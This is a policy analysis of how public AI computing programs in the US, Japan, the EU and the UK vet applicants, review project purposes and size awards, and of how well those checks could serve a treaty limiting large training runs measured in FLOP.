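A check at application cannot show who will use the account later. ABCI forbids users to give their passwords to outsiders without permission, but an operator cannot easily tell whether the person using a valid login is the approved user. Accounts can also be stolen. In May 2020, intruders used stolen credentials to enter academic supercomputers, including the UK's ARCHER, in several European countries, and several centers closed their machines to users while they investigated. ACCESS reduces the risk a little by usually refusing to extend projects for university courses, so that operators can close accounts that students no longer need.

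A hidden sponsor is harder to detect than a false identity, because the user's stated identity may be accurate. NAIRR applicants must mention any funding for the proposed work, and the program publishes the project leader's name with details of the allocation. A journalist or a foreign government could compare that name with other public records. Other team members are less publicly visible, and the form shows only the funding that applicants disclose. In Japan, AIST's declaration covers payments from foreign governments to individuals but not funding to their organizations.

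Ownership can also change during a project. If a foreign company bought the startup and kept its name, address and staff, AIST Solutions might never find out, because no clause in the agreement obliges the startup to report the sale. Customers must promptly report changes to the information in their application, but the form covers only the company's name, address and users, not its shareholders. The agreement also forbids customers to transfer their contracts without consent, but a sale of shares does not break that rule because the same company remains the customer. Nor would the staff automatically have to change their deemed-export declarations, since AIST does not count a foreign-owned company in Japan as a foreign organization. AIST Solutions could cancel the startup's access to ABCI if it learned of the sale.

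An applicant's ownership would matter to a treaty body even if the owners were respectable. Two startups with the same parent company could each obtain an allocation, perhaps in different countries, and train parts of one model. Reviewers at each program would see a separate company with its own staff and a modest request.

### Comparison with know-your-customer rules

Banks must verify who their customers are and, when a customer is a company, who ultimately owns or controls it. Several proposals, including the one by Al Ramiah and colleagues, would extend this "know your customer" duty to cloud computing. In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would require American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and of the people who own or control corporate customers.

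Public programs already collect more information about the people and the work than the Commerce proposal would require. They have a description of the project, a list of the team and the name of the person responsible for it. A cloud provider could satisfy an identity rule without knowing which engineers use the chips. The Commerce proposal has stronger requirements on ownership, which the public programs largely leave out of their eligibility rules. It also makes the provider responsible for checking customers, while ABCI and ACCESS leave much of the checking to the customer's responsible user or project leader, who has an interest in getting the machine time.

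The programs collect most of the information needed for the treaty's first function, identifying users, but a rival state could not yet rely on it. ABCI comes closest because it collects identity documents and information about second affiliations and foreign influence. AIST Solutions would have to inspect the documents itself, ask who owns each company and require customers to report if their company is sold before a treaty could use its records. Stronger login checks would help connect each account with the person named on the form. These changes would cost little compared with the machines, but they would not stop a host state from inventing a user.

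Privacy may be a greater obstacle than cost. AIST promises to use the personal information in users' deemed-export declarations only for export control and related internal work. It also tells them that it will share their status with the ministry where a permit requires it. Japan would have to change those terms before it could show the declarations to foreign inspectors.

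## What reviewers check before computing time is granted

Reviewers decide whether a project merits the computing time it requests. Applicants describe the work, estimate how much computing it needs and show that they can carry it out. A treaty inspector would read the same documents to check what kind of model the team plans to train and whether the agreement allows it.

### Three pages for the NAIRR

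A research team applies to the NAIRR with a description of up to three pages. According to Dahan and colleagues, about one page should cover the scientific goal, the timetable and the plan for publishing results. Another page covers the computing estimate, including the models, software and datasets the team will use. The rest is for technical support, legal restrictions on code or data, and the team's experience. In its first call, the NAIRR Pilot told applicants to leave out proprietary information because staff from several sites would read the requests. That rule would make it easier to show the requests to foreign inspectors.

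At least two peer reviewers read each request. They apply six criteria:

- fit with the program's focus areas
- readiness to start and make progress soon
- technical feasibility
- need for the NAIRR's resources in particular
- the team's knowledge and experience
- a justified estimate of the computing required

Much of the official advice to applicants is about estimating how much computing time they need. In *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, Michael and Middelkoop (2025) compare the reviewer's task to grading a math problem. In one of their examples of a weak request, the applicants ask for 18,000 node-hours on servers with four GPUs each, or 72,000 GPU-hours. They cite earlier experiments that took between 500 and 2,000 GPU-hours, but don't show how they calculated the total from those figures.

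One example application, described as excellent, plans 200 training runs across four tasks. The applicants estimate about 500 GPU-hours per run from their own recent work and multiply that by the number of runs. The slide showing the example hides the names of the model and the main dataset, but the calculation is just as easy to check without them. This kind of review is good at catching waste but reveals little about what a model will learn.

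A committee with a representative from every resource provider then matches the successful projects to machines. It can change the machine or the number of hours. Some providers are companies, and applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask to keep their proposals hidden from those companies. The program also has a quicker route for small trials of up to three months. Applicants for these trials fill in an online form, can add a one-page document, and receive a decision within two weeks.

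### Rivals as reviewers in the UK

For its 2026 *AI open access call*, the UK used distributed peer review, in which the applicants judge one another's proposals. The method is meant for funders and facilities that receive more applications than a fixed panel can handle. NSF tried it in 2013, when each applicant reviewed seven proposals, according to *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (2020). The British version has six steps:

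1. UKRI staff check that the applicant is eligible and that the topic fits the call.
2. UKRI sends each applicant up to five proposals from a different review pool. Applicants therefore cannot improve their own ranking by marking others down.
3. Applicants have three to four weeks to give each proposal between one and five stars, with written comments. If they miss the deadline, UKRI rejects their own application.
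4. UKRI sorts the applications into three tiers after the reviews.
5. The top tier receives computing time first. If there is not enough for everyone, UKRI uses "partial randomisation", a lottery among applications that the reviewers rated highly. Any remaining time goes to the middle tier, again by lottery if necessary.
6. Officials from UKRI and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade make the final decision.

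Reviewers consider whether the project fits the call's scientific priorities, is likely to produce credible results, and is ambitious or new. Applicants must also show that they have used GPUs before and cannot make progress without more of them. Reviewers also assess ethics and responsible innovation, including how the team will manage any problems.

Reviewers may know little about a proposal's subject. UKRI's *Distributed Peer Review* (2025), the rules for an earlier access route, ruled out any filtering when assigning proposals to reviewers. The newer *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* still warns reviewers that they may read work from other disciplines. It recommends at least 250 words of comments and tells reviewers not to ask questions, because applicants cannot reply. A fusion physicist who did not understand a biology team's dataset could record a weakness and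 deduct a star without being able to ask about it.

This approach appeals to UKRI because it avoids having to recruit and convene a panel. *FAIR-Compute* (2026) reports that operators of British research computing facilities described allocation reviews that took 60 to 100 person-hours. It identifies manual peer review, rather than hardware, as the main administrative constraint, and recommends a lighter route for small requests, in which facilities would monitor use instead of conducting a full review beforehand. An earlier British call, the *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity call for researchers*, relied on an independent panel of AI researchers, who would be better able to recognize an unusual training plan.

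A lottery might appeal to suspicious treaty partners, since a government could not be sure of getting computing time for a project it favoured. But the British lottery covers only part of the process, and officials make the final decision.

### Japan's discount for open research

ABCI charges a standard rate and a lower one for "development acceleration use". ABCI's *Development Acceleration Use* sets conditions in four areas for the 2025 fiscal year.

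The project's **purpose** must be on a list that includes developing or tuning advanced AI models, preparing training data, applying AI in other fields and training specialists. For **openness**, the customer must agree to the publication of its name, the responsible user's name, the project's purpose and a yearly report on results. Universities, public bodies and nonprofits in Japan qualify by **user type**. Other customers can qualify by **source of funds** if their work is part of a project supported by public research money. In the previous fiscal year, small and medium-sized companies could also qualify without public funding.

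Customers who rely on public funding must supply copies of the contract and the award notice. For a treaty, these documents are better evidence than a paragraph in an application, because another agency has already examined the project and recorded what it is paying for. A team that wanted to misstate its purpose would have to deceive both the funding agency and the compute program, or get help from one of them.

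However, these conditions only determine the price. A company that does not meet them can still apply for standard use. The list of purposes begins with developing advanced AI models, so a team that wanted to train a general chatbot could state that purpose and still get the discount.

### A chatbot described as a protein model

Suppose a team asks for computing time to train "a protein language model" but intends to train a general chatbot. The cover story is plausible because a protein language model learns patterns in strings of letters, much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. Biologists write a protein as one of these strings, with one letter for each amino acid.

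The application describes a model with three billion parameters and a dataset of 100 million proteins, averaging 300 amino acids each. If each letter is one token, one pass through the data takes about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 370 GPU-hours on ABCI 3.0. The team says it will make 200 runs with different settings, so it asks for 74,000 GPU-hours. Reviewers would have little reason to object, since Michael and Middelkoop's excellent example also has 200 runs.

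If the team instead spent the whole allocation on one run, it could use about 10^23 FLOP, enough to train a chatbot with seven billion parameters on roughly 2.5 trillion tokens. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require a report at 10^22 FLOP. Every run in the application is well below that threshold, but the single run would be about ten times the threshold.

Several of the questions would not expose the plan. The GPU-hours are consistent with the stated project, and the same software can train both models. The storage estimate seems more likely to expose it, because the protein data would fill about 30 gigabytes and the chatbot's text about 10 terabytes, but saved copies of the model could explain the difference. Researchers often save these during training so that they can resume after a failure. A copy of the three-billion-parameter model with its training state takes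 40 to 50 gigabytes, so one from each of the 200 runs would account for nearly all the extra space.

NAIRR applicants must also say which datasets they need and how they will obtain them. A team that wanted to hide its real dataset could name a public protein database instead. Reviewers see only the name, so no one would discover the lie without later checking the files on the machine.

Questions about the team's past are harder to answer falsely. NAIRR reviewers look for evidence that the methods have scientific merit and that the team has worked at a similar scale. British reviewers consider the team's previous use of GPUs. A biologist would find it odd if the applicants were five chatbot engineers with no publications on proteins, or if they listed a grant for customer-service software in answer to the NAIRR's question about funding. The team could solve much of this problem by recruiting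 one respected biologist, who might not know about the plan. In the UK, the team's five reviewers might also, by chance, all come from other fields.

These checks would not catch a team that applied honestly to work on a protein model and later switched to a chatbot. The written purpose would still give the operator something to enforce. BriCS's *Acceptable Use*, the rules of the Bristol center that runs Isambard-AI, prohibits activity outside the scope of the award. An operator who discovered the chatbot would only have to prove that it was not a protein model, without having to prove that it was dangerous.

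### Merit review and risk review

Merit reviewers judge whether a project would make good use of scarce machine time. Risk reviewers would judge what harm could result if the project succeeded. For an AI project, they would consider the finished model's dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. A project could pass one review and fail the other. For example, a protein model that is excellent at designing medicines might also be good at designing toxins.

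None of the published criteria for the NAIRR, the AI open access call or ABCI's discount explicitly covers dangerous capabilities. The NAIRR's first call gave priority to research on safe and trustworthy AI, including testing AI systems and making them harder to attack, but it did not require other applicants to assess their own models.

The British ethics criterion comes closest. A reviewer could use it to mark down a team that had ignored an obvious danger, although the criterion does not mention capabilities and the reviewer may have no training in assessing them. UKRI does not use this criterion for the smaller awards in its Gateway route. Instead, a staff member checks that the project uses AI in a new way, has useful outputs and supports government priorities, which include defence.

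Some British documents do mention risk, but not the risk of users' research. The University of Bristol's *Schedule 1*, an extract from the terms of its grant for Isambard-AI, requires the university to investigate its partners and manage any risk to the project. The project is the purchase and operation of the machine, and the terms expressly exclude users' own research from it.

Companies can also apply for AIRR time through Sovereign AI, a government program that invests in British AI firms. It carries out due diligence on them and assesses strategic relevance, technical quality, the need for computing and the applicant's plans to scale up. But Sovereign AI's *Strategic Assets* lists "next-gen models" and "dual-use systems" among its focus areas. Dual-use systems have both civilian and military applications, so a risk reviewer would normally examine them more closely. The hypothetical chatbot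 team might have a better chance of getting computing time through Sovereign AI if it described its project truthfully.

Merit criteria can favour the projects that a treaty would restrict. Applicants benefit from experience of large-scale training and from a convincing case that progress depends on more chips. UKRI's suggested topics for the Gateway route include algorithms that are more accurate and use fewer resources, and some of that work could fall under the research restrictions in the draft by Scher and colleagues. A computer scientist could describe such a project accurately and still impress reviewers.

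### What a treaty would have to add

The programs therefore only partly perform the second function, knowing the purpose. They get a written statement of purpose from a named team, and specialists sometimes check whether it makes sense. But the programs do not define purposes in enough detail for the draft agreement's research rules, and they rarely have independent evidence that the stated purpose is true.

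Reviewers could ask applicants to state the size of their largest planned run in FLOP, the number of parameters and tokens, and any existing model they will start from. A team planning to train a protein model with at most 5 × 10^20 FLOP per run would then have to declare that maximum, and a single run of 10^23 FLOP would break an explicit limit. Applicants could also explain how they will test the model, which depends on its purpose. Developers would test a protein model on how well it predicts the effects of mutations, for example, and a chatbot on how well it answers questions.

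A separate reviewer would need to assess risk, and be able to question the applicants and refuse the project whatever its scientific score. This would lengthen a process that operators already find slow. The program could limit the delay by reserving this review for large training runs and research on general training methods, though some requests for such research would be very small.

Test runs, which the NAIRR encourages, could provide some of the missing evidence. Dahan and colleagues recommend that applicants try their code on the same or similar machines before submitting a full request, to measure how much computing time it needs. A treaty could require a short trial, and a technical reviewer could check that the data consists of proteins and that the code matches the description. The team could still replace the data after receiving its allocation, so someone would have to compare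 the later jobs with the trial.

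## How EuroHPC and the UK grade access by size

At EuroHPC JU and UKRI, the level of review depends largely on how much computing a project requests, and larger requests usually face more scrutiny. Both divide machine time into access modes, which are application routes with their own size limits, durations and review procedures. These modes are a working example of graded permissions, in which users can get small amounts of computing almost on request but must meet more conditions for larger amounts. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues also becomes stricter as training runs grow.

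### EuroHPC's modes for companies

EuroHPC JU's track for AI companies has three access modes. Firms too large for free access can pay for what they use, according to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*.

Playground access is for newcomers and companies with small needs. An applicant briefly explains how its project fits the call, picks one machine and asks for one, two or three months. Under EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025), applications are reviewed in the order they arrive, without competing against each other. The review covers eligibility and technical feasibility and takes at most two working days. Each award is a fixed 5,000 GPU-hours, according to *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers*, a presentation from IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing center. That would keep two or three GPUs running for three months.

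Fast Lane offers up to 50,000 GPU-hours, ten times as much, to small firms and startups that already know how to use a supercomputer. The award again lasts one to three months on a single machine, and approval takes four working days, according to EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*. The decision still depends only on technical feasibility, so nobody has to judge whether the project merits the computing time.

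Companies that want more than that must use Large Scale, which grants time for three, six or twelve months. EuroHPC JU has two application cut-off dates a month and aims to give successful applicants access within ten working days of the cut-off. Its peer-review office organizes the evaluation. After a technical review, a panel of experts called the Industrial Innovation Group selects projects for their innovation and impact. Companies with certain awards from the European Innovation Council, an EU body that funds startups, skip the evaluation and get priority.

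The largest awards run to millions of GPU-hours. IT4Innovations gave a maximum of 2.4 million in late 2025. The call text in Granted's *EuroHPC JU Large Scale Access to AI Factories*, a listing on a grant-search site, allows up to 4.6 million on MareNostrum 5 in Spain, with a limit of 339,000 a month. The call gives 12 months as the shortest project that could use the full amount, but at the monthly limit it would take 13.7 months. No award lasts that long, so the practical limit is about 4.1 million. Neither MareNostrum 5 nor the GPU section of LUMI was accepting new projects because demand was so high.

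### Longer reviews for researchers

The science track for AI grants access more slowly than the industrial modes. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) covers research that relies on AI models, including large language models. Technical and scientific reviewers assess each proposal, and successful teams get access within a month of the cut-off. EuroHPC JU told applicants in June 2025 that projects that already have EU research funding can skip this review.

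The older Regular and Extreme Scale modes cover large computations of any kind, including physics simulations. Each has two cut-off dates a year. Scientific and technical experts take four months to review a Regular application and six months to review an Extreme Scale one. IT4Innovations advises Extreme Scale applicants to explain why a Regular award would not be enough, show that their software is ready for such a large machine, and justify the request with scientific milestones.

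| Mode | Size of award | Duration | Time to decision or access | Basis of decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 5,000 GPU-hours | 1–3 months | 2 working days | Eligibility and technical feasibility |
| Fast Lane | 10,000–50,000 GPU-hours | 1–3 months | 4 working days | Technical feasibility |
| Large Scale | Over 50,000 GPU-hours | 3, 6 or 12 months | 10 working days after cut-off | Technical review, innovation, impact |
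| AI for Science | 20,000–90,000 node-hours | 6 months | 1 month after cut-off | Technical review, excellence, innovation and impact, quality of the plan |
| Regular | 20,000–1.8 million node-hours | 12 months | 4 months after cut-off | As for AI for Science |
| Extreme Scale | 100,000–3 million node-hours | 12 months | 6 months after cut-off | As for AI for Science |

Some of the node-hours in the Regular and Extreme Scale modes are on servers without GPUs, so the modes' upper limits do not convert directly into GPU-hours. The lower limits are easier to compare. The smallest Regular award on Leonardo's GPU servers is 25,000 node-hours, or 100,000 GPU-hours at four GPUs per server. A physicist would wait four months for that award, while a startup that asked for 2 million GPU-hours through Large Scale could start training in two weeks.

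Scrutiny therefore rises with size within the industrial modes and within the traditional ones, but not across the whole program, because the applicant's sector matters as much as the amount of computing. A treaty body that copied these rules would spend longer examining a university's simulation than a company's language model that used twenty times as much computing.

### The UK's ladder

UKRI's lowest tier is the Gateway route, which offers 10,000 GPU-hours for three months. It is for first-time users and teams that want to test their code before applying for more. Admission used to be nearly automatic. Under UKRI (2025), a staff member checked whether the project was in scope, whether access would help it and whether anyone had raised compliance concerns.

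UKRI has since made Gateway more competitive. Every two weeks, staff now award time using the same tiers and partial lottery as the open access call. Applicants who have never used the AIRR get priority. The estimated wait is now one month, down from a maximum of two, but more eligible projects may receive no time.

Rapid Access gives small and medium-sized businesses 20,000 GPU-hours for three months. UKRI wants them to get access with "a minimum amount of friction", and a staff member reviews each application using the same three questions once used for Gateway applications. In both routes, a project that has used more than 90 percent of its award can ask once for another 50 percent of the original amount. A Rapid Access project can therefore reach 30,000 GPU-hours without outside review.

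The next step was the Innovator route, which closed to applications in January 2026. It offered between 50,000 and 150,000 GPU-hours over six months, and applicants reviewed one another's proposals. UKRI expected applicants to have already used a Gateway or Rapid Access award (*Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*). If they had not, the first month of the Innovator award was a trial, and UKRI held back the full amount until the team had shown that its use of the machine was "feasible and scalable", for example by using at least 10,000 GPU-hours.

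The trial protected UKRI against waste. If a team had won 150,000 GPU-hours and then found that its software ran properly on only eight chips, those chips would have used fewer than 6,000 GPU-hours a month, even if they ran day and night. UKRI would have noticed early and could have given the remaining time to someone else.

The open access call took over the Innovator route's subject areas in the summer of 2026 and raised the maximum award to 1.4 million GPU-hours, over six or twelve months. It had 8 million GPU-hours in total, enough for only five awards of the largest size. Previous GPU use counted in an applicant's favour. The call replaced the trial month with usage quotas, which spread a project's computing over its lifetime. It has closed too, and the UK government lists only Gateway and Rapid Access as current routes.

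Startups could also apply for a large allocation without first using a smaller one. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* made up to 1 million GPU-hours available to each company, and its published criteria do not include earlier use of the AIRR. In three months it received over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU-hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI would need about 17 months to supply that much if it ran nothing else.

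### Testing the ladder as a template

Treaty designers could borrow a good deal from these programs. Small users get a quick answer, and reviewers spend their time on the few projects that could use a large part of a machine. Applicants also build up a record before they receive millions of GPU-hours. IT4Innovations applies the same idea to its own machines, limiting *Multi-year Open Access* to project leaders who have completed at least one earlier project there and entered the results in the center's information system.

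The programs chose their size thresholds for convenience. EuroHPC JU (2025) describes its application process as "faster and simpler" to suit industry. The 50,000 GPU-hour threshold between Fast Lane and Large Scale separates requests that staff can handle quickly from those that justify convening a panel. The threshold is the same for older and newer chips, although 50,000 GPU-hours on JUPITER can do about three times as much AI training as on Leonardo.

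The programs also reward past use for reasons that have little to do with safety. Using 10,000 GPU-hours in a month shows that a team can keep many chips busy. A team preparing a prohibited training run would do this easily, and might do it better than an honest biology group still learning to use the machine. A record would be more useful for a treaty if it showed that the team's earlier jobs matched its approved plans.

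Speed targets are also a problem because the easiest way for late reviewers to catch up is to ask fewer questions. A full Fast Lane award on chips like the H100 could support a training run several times larger than the draft agreement's reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP, and the American and Chinese inspectors would have only four working days to decide on it. Large Scale has 21 cut-off dates between January 2026 and early January 2027, so its panel would often have to finish one batch just as the next arrived.

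A two-day decision is reasonable for a project too small to matter, but reviewers see the size of only one request, and a team can make several.

### Splitting a large project

Suppose a British startup wants 150,000 GPU-hours to train a single model. It could have applied for an Innovator award, which had a maximum of 150,000 GPU-hours and required peer review. Instead, five of its employees each apply for Rapid Access as the leader of a separate project. Five awards of 20,000 GPU-hours, plus top-ups totaling 50,000, provide the full 150,000. UKRI sets no limit on the number of Rapid Access applications from one organization.

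The five projects could also run one after another. The first could train the model until its allocation ran out and save a copy, which the second could load and continue training. For a model with seven billion parameters, the saved file, including the training state, would take about 100 gigabytes, which an ordinary one-gigabit connection can transfer in about 15 minutes. The startup could also move the file to another country's supercomputer, where the operators would know nothing about the earlier awards.

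UKRI's staff might well notice five similar applications from one small company. They would have firmer grounds to object in the Gateway route, where each application "must be standalone", though a researcher can apply any number of times. For the open access call, UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* let each person lead only one application but let organizations submit any number. The government also would not consider the same company through both that call and Sovereign AI. EuroHPC JU's Playground and Fast Lane pages limit each request to one machine but do not mention repeat applications.

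Most researchers who split their work across applications have innocent reasons. UKRI encourages a small test before a large application, and two doctoral students in one laboratory may have separate projects that start from the same model. Funders sometimes discourage splitting because it wastes reviewers' time. Sigma2 (2026), which runs Norway's national computing services, encourages groups with overlapping work to submit a single proposal. EPSRC (2025), the British funder of engineering and physical sciences, required each proposal from the same leader to be "a unique and distinct project".

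Such rules depend on how applicants describe their work. A startup could call its first project "a language model for chemistry" and the next "adapting a language model to medical questions". Both titles could be accurate even if the projects train the same model.

### Adding up awards

A program could base the level of review on the total compute an applicant has been awarded. PC2, the supercomputing center at Paderborn University in Germany, has a simple version of this rule. Under its *Frequently Asked Questions*, a professor or other researcher with a doctorate can lead several small projects, but the projects together may receive no more than 10,000 GPU-hours a year. If UKRI applied the same limit to Gateway, each researcher could have one full award a year and would have to apply through a route for larger awards to get more.

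Totalling compute by company rather than by person would stop the startup with five project leaders, unless its owners set up a second company. UKRI already collects part of the information it would need. It asks companies for their subsidy history and reassesses the subsidy before granting a top-up. That process tracks the value of public support to a business, so it would also have to count computing and include universities.

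A compute agreement would also need to track the total computation used to train each model. Each applicant would name the model it planned to start from. When the award ended, the operator would record the computation used and take a digital fingerprint of the saved model, a short code calculated from the file. If another team later applied to continue training that model, the operator would match the fingerprint and add the two amounts. A startup with one Fast Lane award of 50,000 GPU-hours could not get a second Fast Lane award for the same model, because the combined 100,000 GPU-hours would require a Large Scale review.

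Fingerprints would help honest teams keep an accurate record, but they would not expose a dishonest team, because changing a single parameter gives the file a new fingerprint and leaves the model almost exactly as capable. An inspector could also check how large the model's errors are when training starts. A language model with random parameters makes large errors at first, and these fall steeply early in training, so a supposedly new model that starts with small errors has probably been trained before. But the users' own software normally records the errors, so the inspector would need measurements that the users could not alter, such as the hardware receipts that Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed.

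Programs in different countries would also have to share their totals, including those for private clusters if the agreement allowed work to move between them. EuroHPC JU already has a reason to check an applicant's past awards, because failing to submit a final report can disqualify later proposals, according to IZUM, which operates the Vega supercomputer in Slovenia. A shared register would extend this kind of check to past computing on other countries' machines, though companies might object to rivals' governments learning which models they were developing.

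The Innovator trial month could be adapted more easily. An operator could release the first 10,000 GPU-hours, compare the jobs with the approved plan, and release the next instalment only if they matched. In a project of 150,000 GPU-hours, a team that switched to a forbidden model at the start would receive less than 7 percent of its allocation before the first check. A team could still follow the plan for a month and switch later, so the operator would have to repeat the check. Monthly limits like those on MareNostrum 5 would restrict how much compute a team could use between checks.

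Programs could keep their speed targets for small projects but suspend the deadline whenever the running total crossed a treaty threshold. Grading by size would still miss the research that Article VIII of the draft agreement restricts at any scale, some of which would fit within a Playground award. To catch it, programs could ask every applicant whether the project would develop general training methods and send such projects to a slower review, though some first-time users would then wait weeks for 5,000 GPU-hours.

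## Award sizes compared with training thresholds

Public programs award computing in GPU-hours or node-hours, while laws and draft treaties set their limits in FLOP. An inspector has to convert between these units to judge whether an award could support a restricted training run. The arithmetic is simple, but the result can easily be wrong by a factor of two or three because it depends on the chip, the number format and the team's software.

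### Converting GPU-hours to FLOP

An Nvidia H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40 percent utilization, one GPU-hour yields 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4, or about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP. At that rate, it takes about 7,000 GPU-hours to reach 10^22 FLOP, the Monitored Threshold in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, and about 700,000 to reach 10^24, the Strict Threshold. The chips in Isambard-AI, JUPITER and ABCI 3.0 have about the same peak speed as the H100.

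Other chips give quite different results at the same utilization:

| Chip and number format | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | FLOP per GPU-hour | GPU-hours to reach 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU in ABCI's 2018 machine, 16-bit | 126 | 1.8 × 10^17 | 55,000 |
| Nvidia A100, 16-bit | 312 | 4.5 × 10^17 | 22,000 |
| Nvidia H100, 16-bit | 989 | 1.4 × 10^18 | 7,000 |
| Nvidia H100, 8-bit | 1,979 | 2.8 × 10^18 | 3,500 |
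| AMD MI355X, 16-bit | 2,500 | 3.6 × 10^18 | 2,800 |

IT4Innovations lists the A100, a 2020 chip, in Leonardo and four smaller EuroHPC JU machines. In the UK, a GPU-hour on Zenith, which has MI355X chips, is worth about two and a half GPU-hours on Isambard-AI.

Training a model with a given number of parameters and tokens takes about the same number of operations in 8-bit as in 16-bit format, but an H100 can perform 8-bit operations twice as fast. Switching to 8-bit would therefore double the size of the training run allowed under a limit in GPU-hours, but not under a limit in FLOP. The gap may widen with newer hardware. Vladimir Nesov, commenting under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, puts the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's Rubin chips at 4.4 times their 16-bit speed.

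DeepSeek's training run for its V3 model gives a rough check on these assumptions. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report gives about 2.8 million GPU-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 for export to China with the same peak speed for this kind of arithmetic. The run took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, an average of 300 trillion operations a second per chip. That is 30 percent of the chip's 16-bit peak but only 15 percent of its 8-bit peak, although DeepSeek did much of the training in 8-bit numbers. The assumed 40 percent is therefore slightly high for a large run, and doubling the result for 8-bit training gives close to an upper limit.

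### Where the awards fall

The next table applies the H100's 16-bit figure to awards from the European, British and Japanese programs. The last column shows how the draft agreement would treat a new model if a team used its whole award on one training run.

| Award | GPU-hours | FLOP | Under the draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC Playground | 5,000 | 7 × 10^21 | No report |
| UK Gateway | 10,000 | 1.4 × 10^22 | Approval needed |
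| UK Rapid Access | 20,000 | 2.8 × 10^22 | Approval needed |
| EuroHPC Fast Lane, maximum | 50,000 | 7 × 10^22 | Approval needed |
| ABCI frontier program, minimum | 553,000 | 8 × 10^23 | Approval needed |
| UK Sovereign AI, maximum | 1 million | 1.4 × 10^24 | Prohibited |
| UK open access call, maximum | 1.4 million | 2 × 10^24 | Prohibited |
| EuroHPC Large Scale, maximum in late 2025 | 2.4 million | 3.4 × 10^24 | Prohibited |
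| EuroHPC Large Scale, practical maximum on MareNostrum 5 | 4.1 million | 5.8 × 10^24 | Prohibited |
| All of Isambard-AI for a year | 47.7 million | 6.8 × 10^25 | Prohibited |

Few teams would spend a whole award this way, because they also use GPU-hours to test code, repeat failed runs and evaluate the finished model. The figures are therefore best read as what an award could support.

The smallest awards are close to the Monitored Threshold. With a Playground award, a startup could train a one-billion-parameter model on about 1.2 trillion tokens without having to report it. If the startup switched to 8-bit numbers and kept the same utilization, it could reach 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP and would need approval from the American and Chinese inspectors. A Gateway team whose code achieved 20 percent utilization would stay below the threshold, even though its award is twice as large as the startup's.

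A treaty body could avoid arguing about efficiency by assuming that every chip runs at its full 8-bit speed. On that assumption, 1,400 H100-hours would reach the Monitored Threshold, and every award in the table would need a report. The rule would be easy to check, but beginners would have to do paperwork meant for far larger projects.

ABCI's new program for frontier models requires customers to reserve at least 32 servers, or 256 GPUs, for at least 90 days. That minimum comes to 8 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the upper threshold of 10^24 FLOP, above which training would be banned. A customer who kept the same servers for the full period the program allows, from July 1, 2026 to March 30, 2027, would pass the threshold after about 114 days and finish with 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

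The largest European awards are comparable to the compute DeepSeek used to train V3. A company awarded the practical maximum on MareNostrum 5 would have almost one and a half times as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek used. The general rules do not prevent even larger awards, since EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* gives no upper limit for Large Scale access.

IT4Innovations gives a maximum of 220,000 node-hours on each of JUPITER and Leonardo. Both machines have four GPUs per node, so either award comes to 880,000 GPU-hours. A team could use these for about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training on JUPITER, which the draft would prohibit, but only about 4 × 10^23 FLOP on Leonardo's A100s, which would need approval. Applicants for the two awards would have requested the same number of node-hours and passed the same kind of review.

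NAIRR awards are harder to compare with the thresholds because the program's contributors offer many kinds of hardware and measure it in different units. The example application that Michael and Middelkoop describe as excellent totals about 100,000 GPU-hours, or 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP on H100s. That total falls in the middle band, although each of the application's 200 runs would use only about 7 × 10^20 FLOP.

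### Thresholds already in law

Existing laws use higher thresholds than the draft agreement, and they impose duties on developers instead of banning large runs. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP normally counts as general-purpose AI if it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The provider must document the model and publish a summary of its training data. Above 10^25 FLOP, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and the provider must notify the Commission, test the model and manage its risks. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million.

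On H100s, these thresholds correspond to about 70,000, 7 million and 70 million GPU-hours. A full Fast Lane award falls just below the first threshold, and any of the million-hour awards exceeds it. Only the whole of Isambard-AI, running for about two months, could reach the second. Running it for a full year would fall short of the third in 16-bit arithmetic but would exceed it in 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilization, with 1.4 × 10^26 operations.

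One European competition might produce a larger award. According to DIGITAL SME's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*, the winner gets up to 2.5 percent of EuroHPC capacity for a year. If that share applied to all of the network's roughly 57,000 GPUs, about half of which are as fast as an H100, the award would be about 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

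A university could cross a legal threshold without taking on any duties, because the AI Act does not apply to models that researchers develop and use solely for scientific research, and its rules on general-purpose models cover those that a provider places on the European market. The draft agreement has no such exemption. A public program that complied with European and Californian law could therefore host training runs a hundred times larger than the middle band's lower limit, and several that the draft would prohibit.

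### Several awards for one model

If a developer has several awards, the FLOP in one award is a poor measure of the compute used to train its model. Two Playground awards together would exceed the Monitored Threshold, and about fourteen full Fast Lane awards would reach the Strict Threshold. If each Fast Lane award lasted one month, a startup that repeatedly saved its model and reapplied could reach the Strict Threshold in little more than a year.

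Teams could train larger models by pooling their GPU time. The British open access call offered 8 million GPU-hours in total, or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is eleven times the Strict Threshold and slightly above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. UKRI was unlikely to allocate it all to one model, since the call covered subjects from fusion to medicine. But a government that wanted to train a large model through such a call could approve several unremarkable-looking proposals from cooperating teams.

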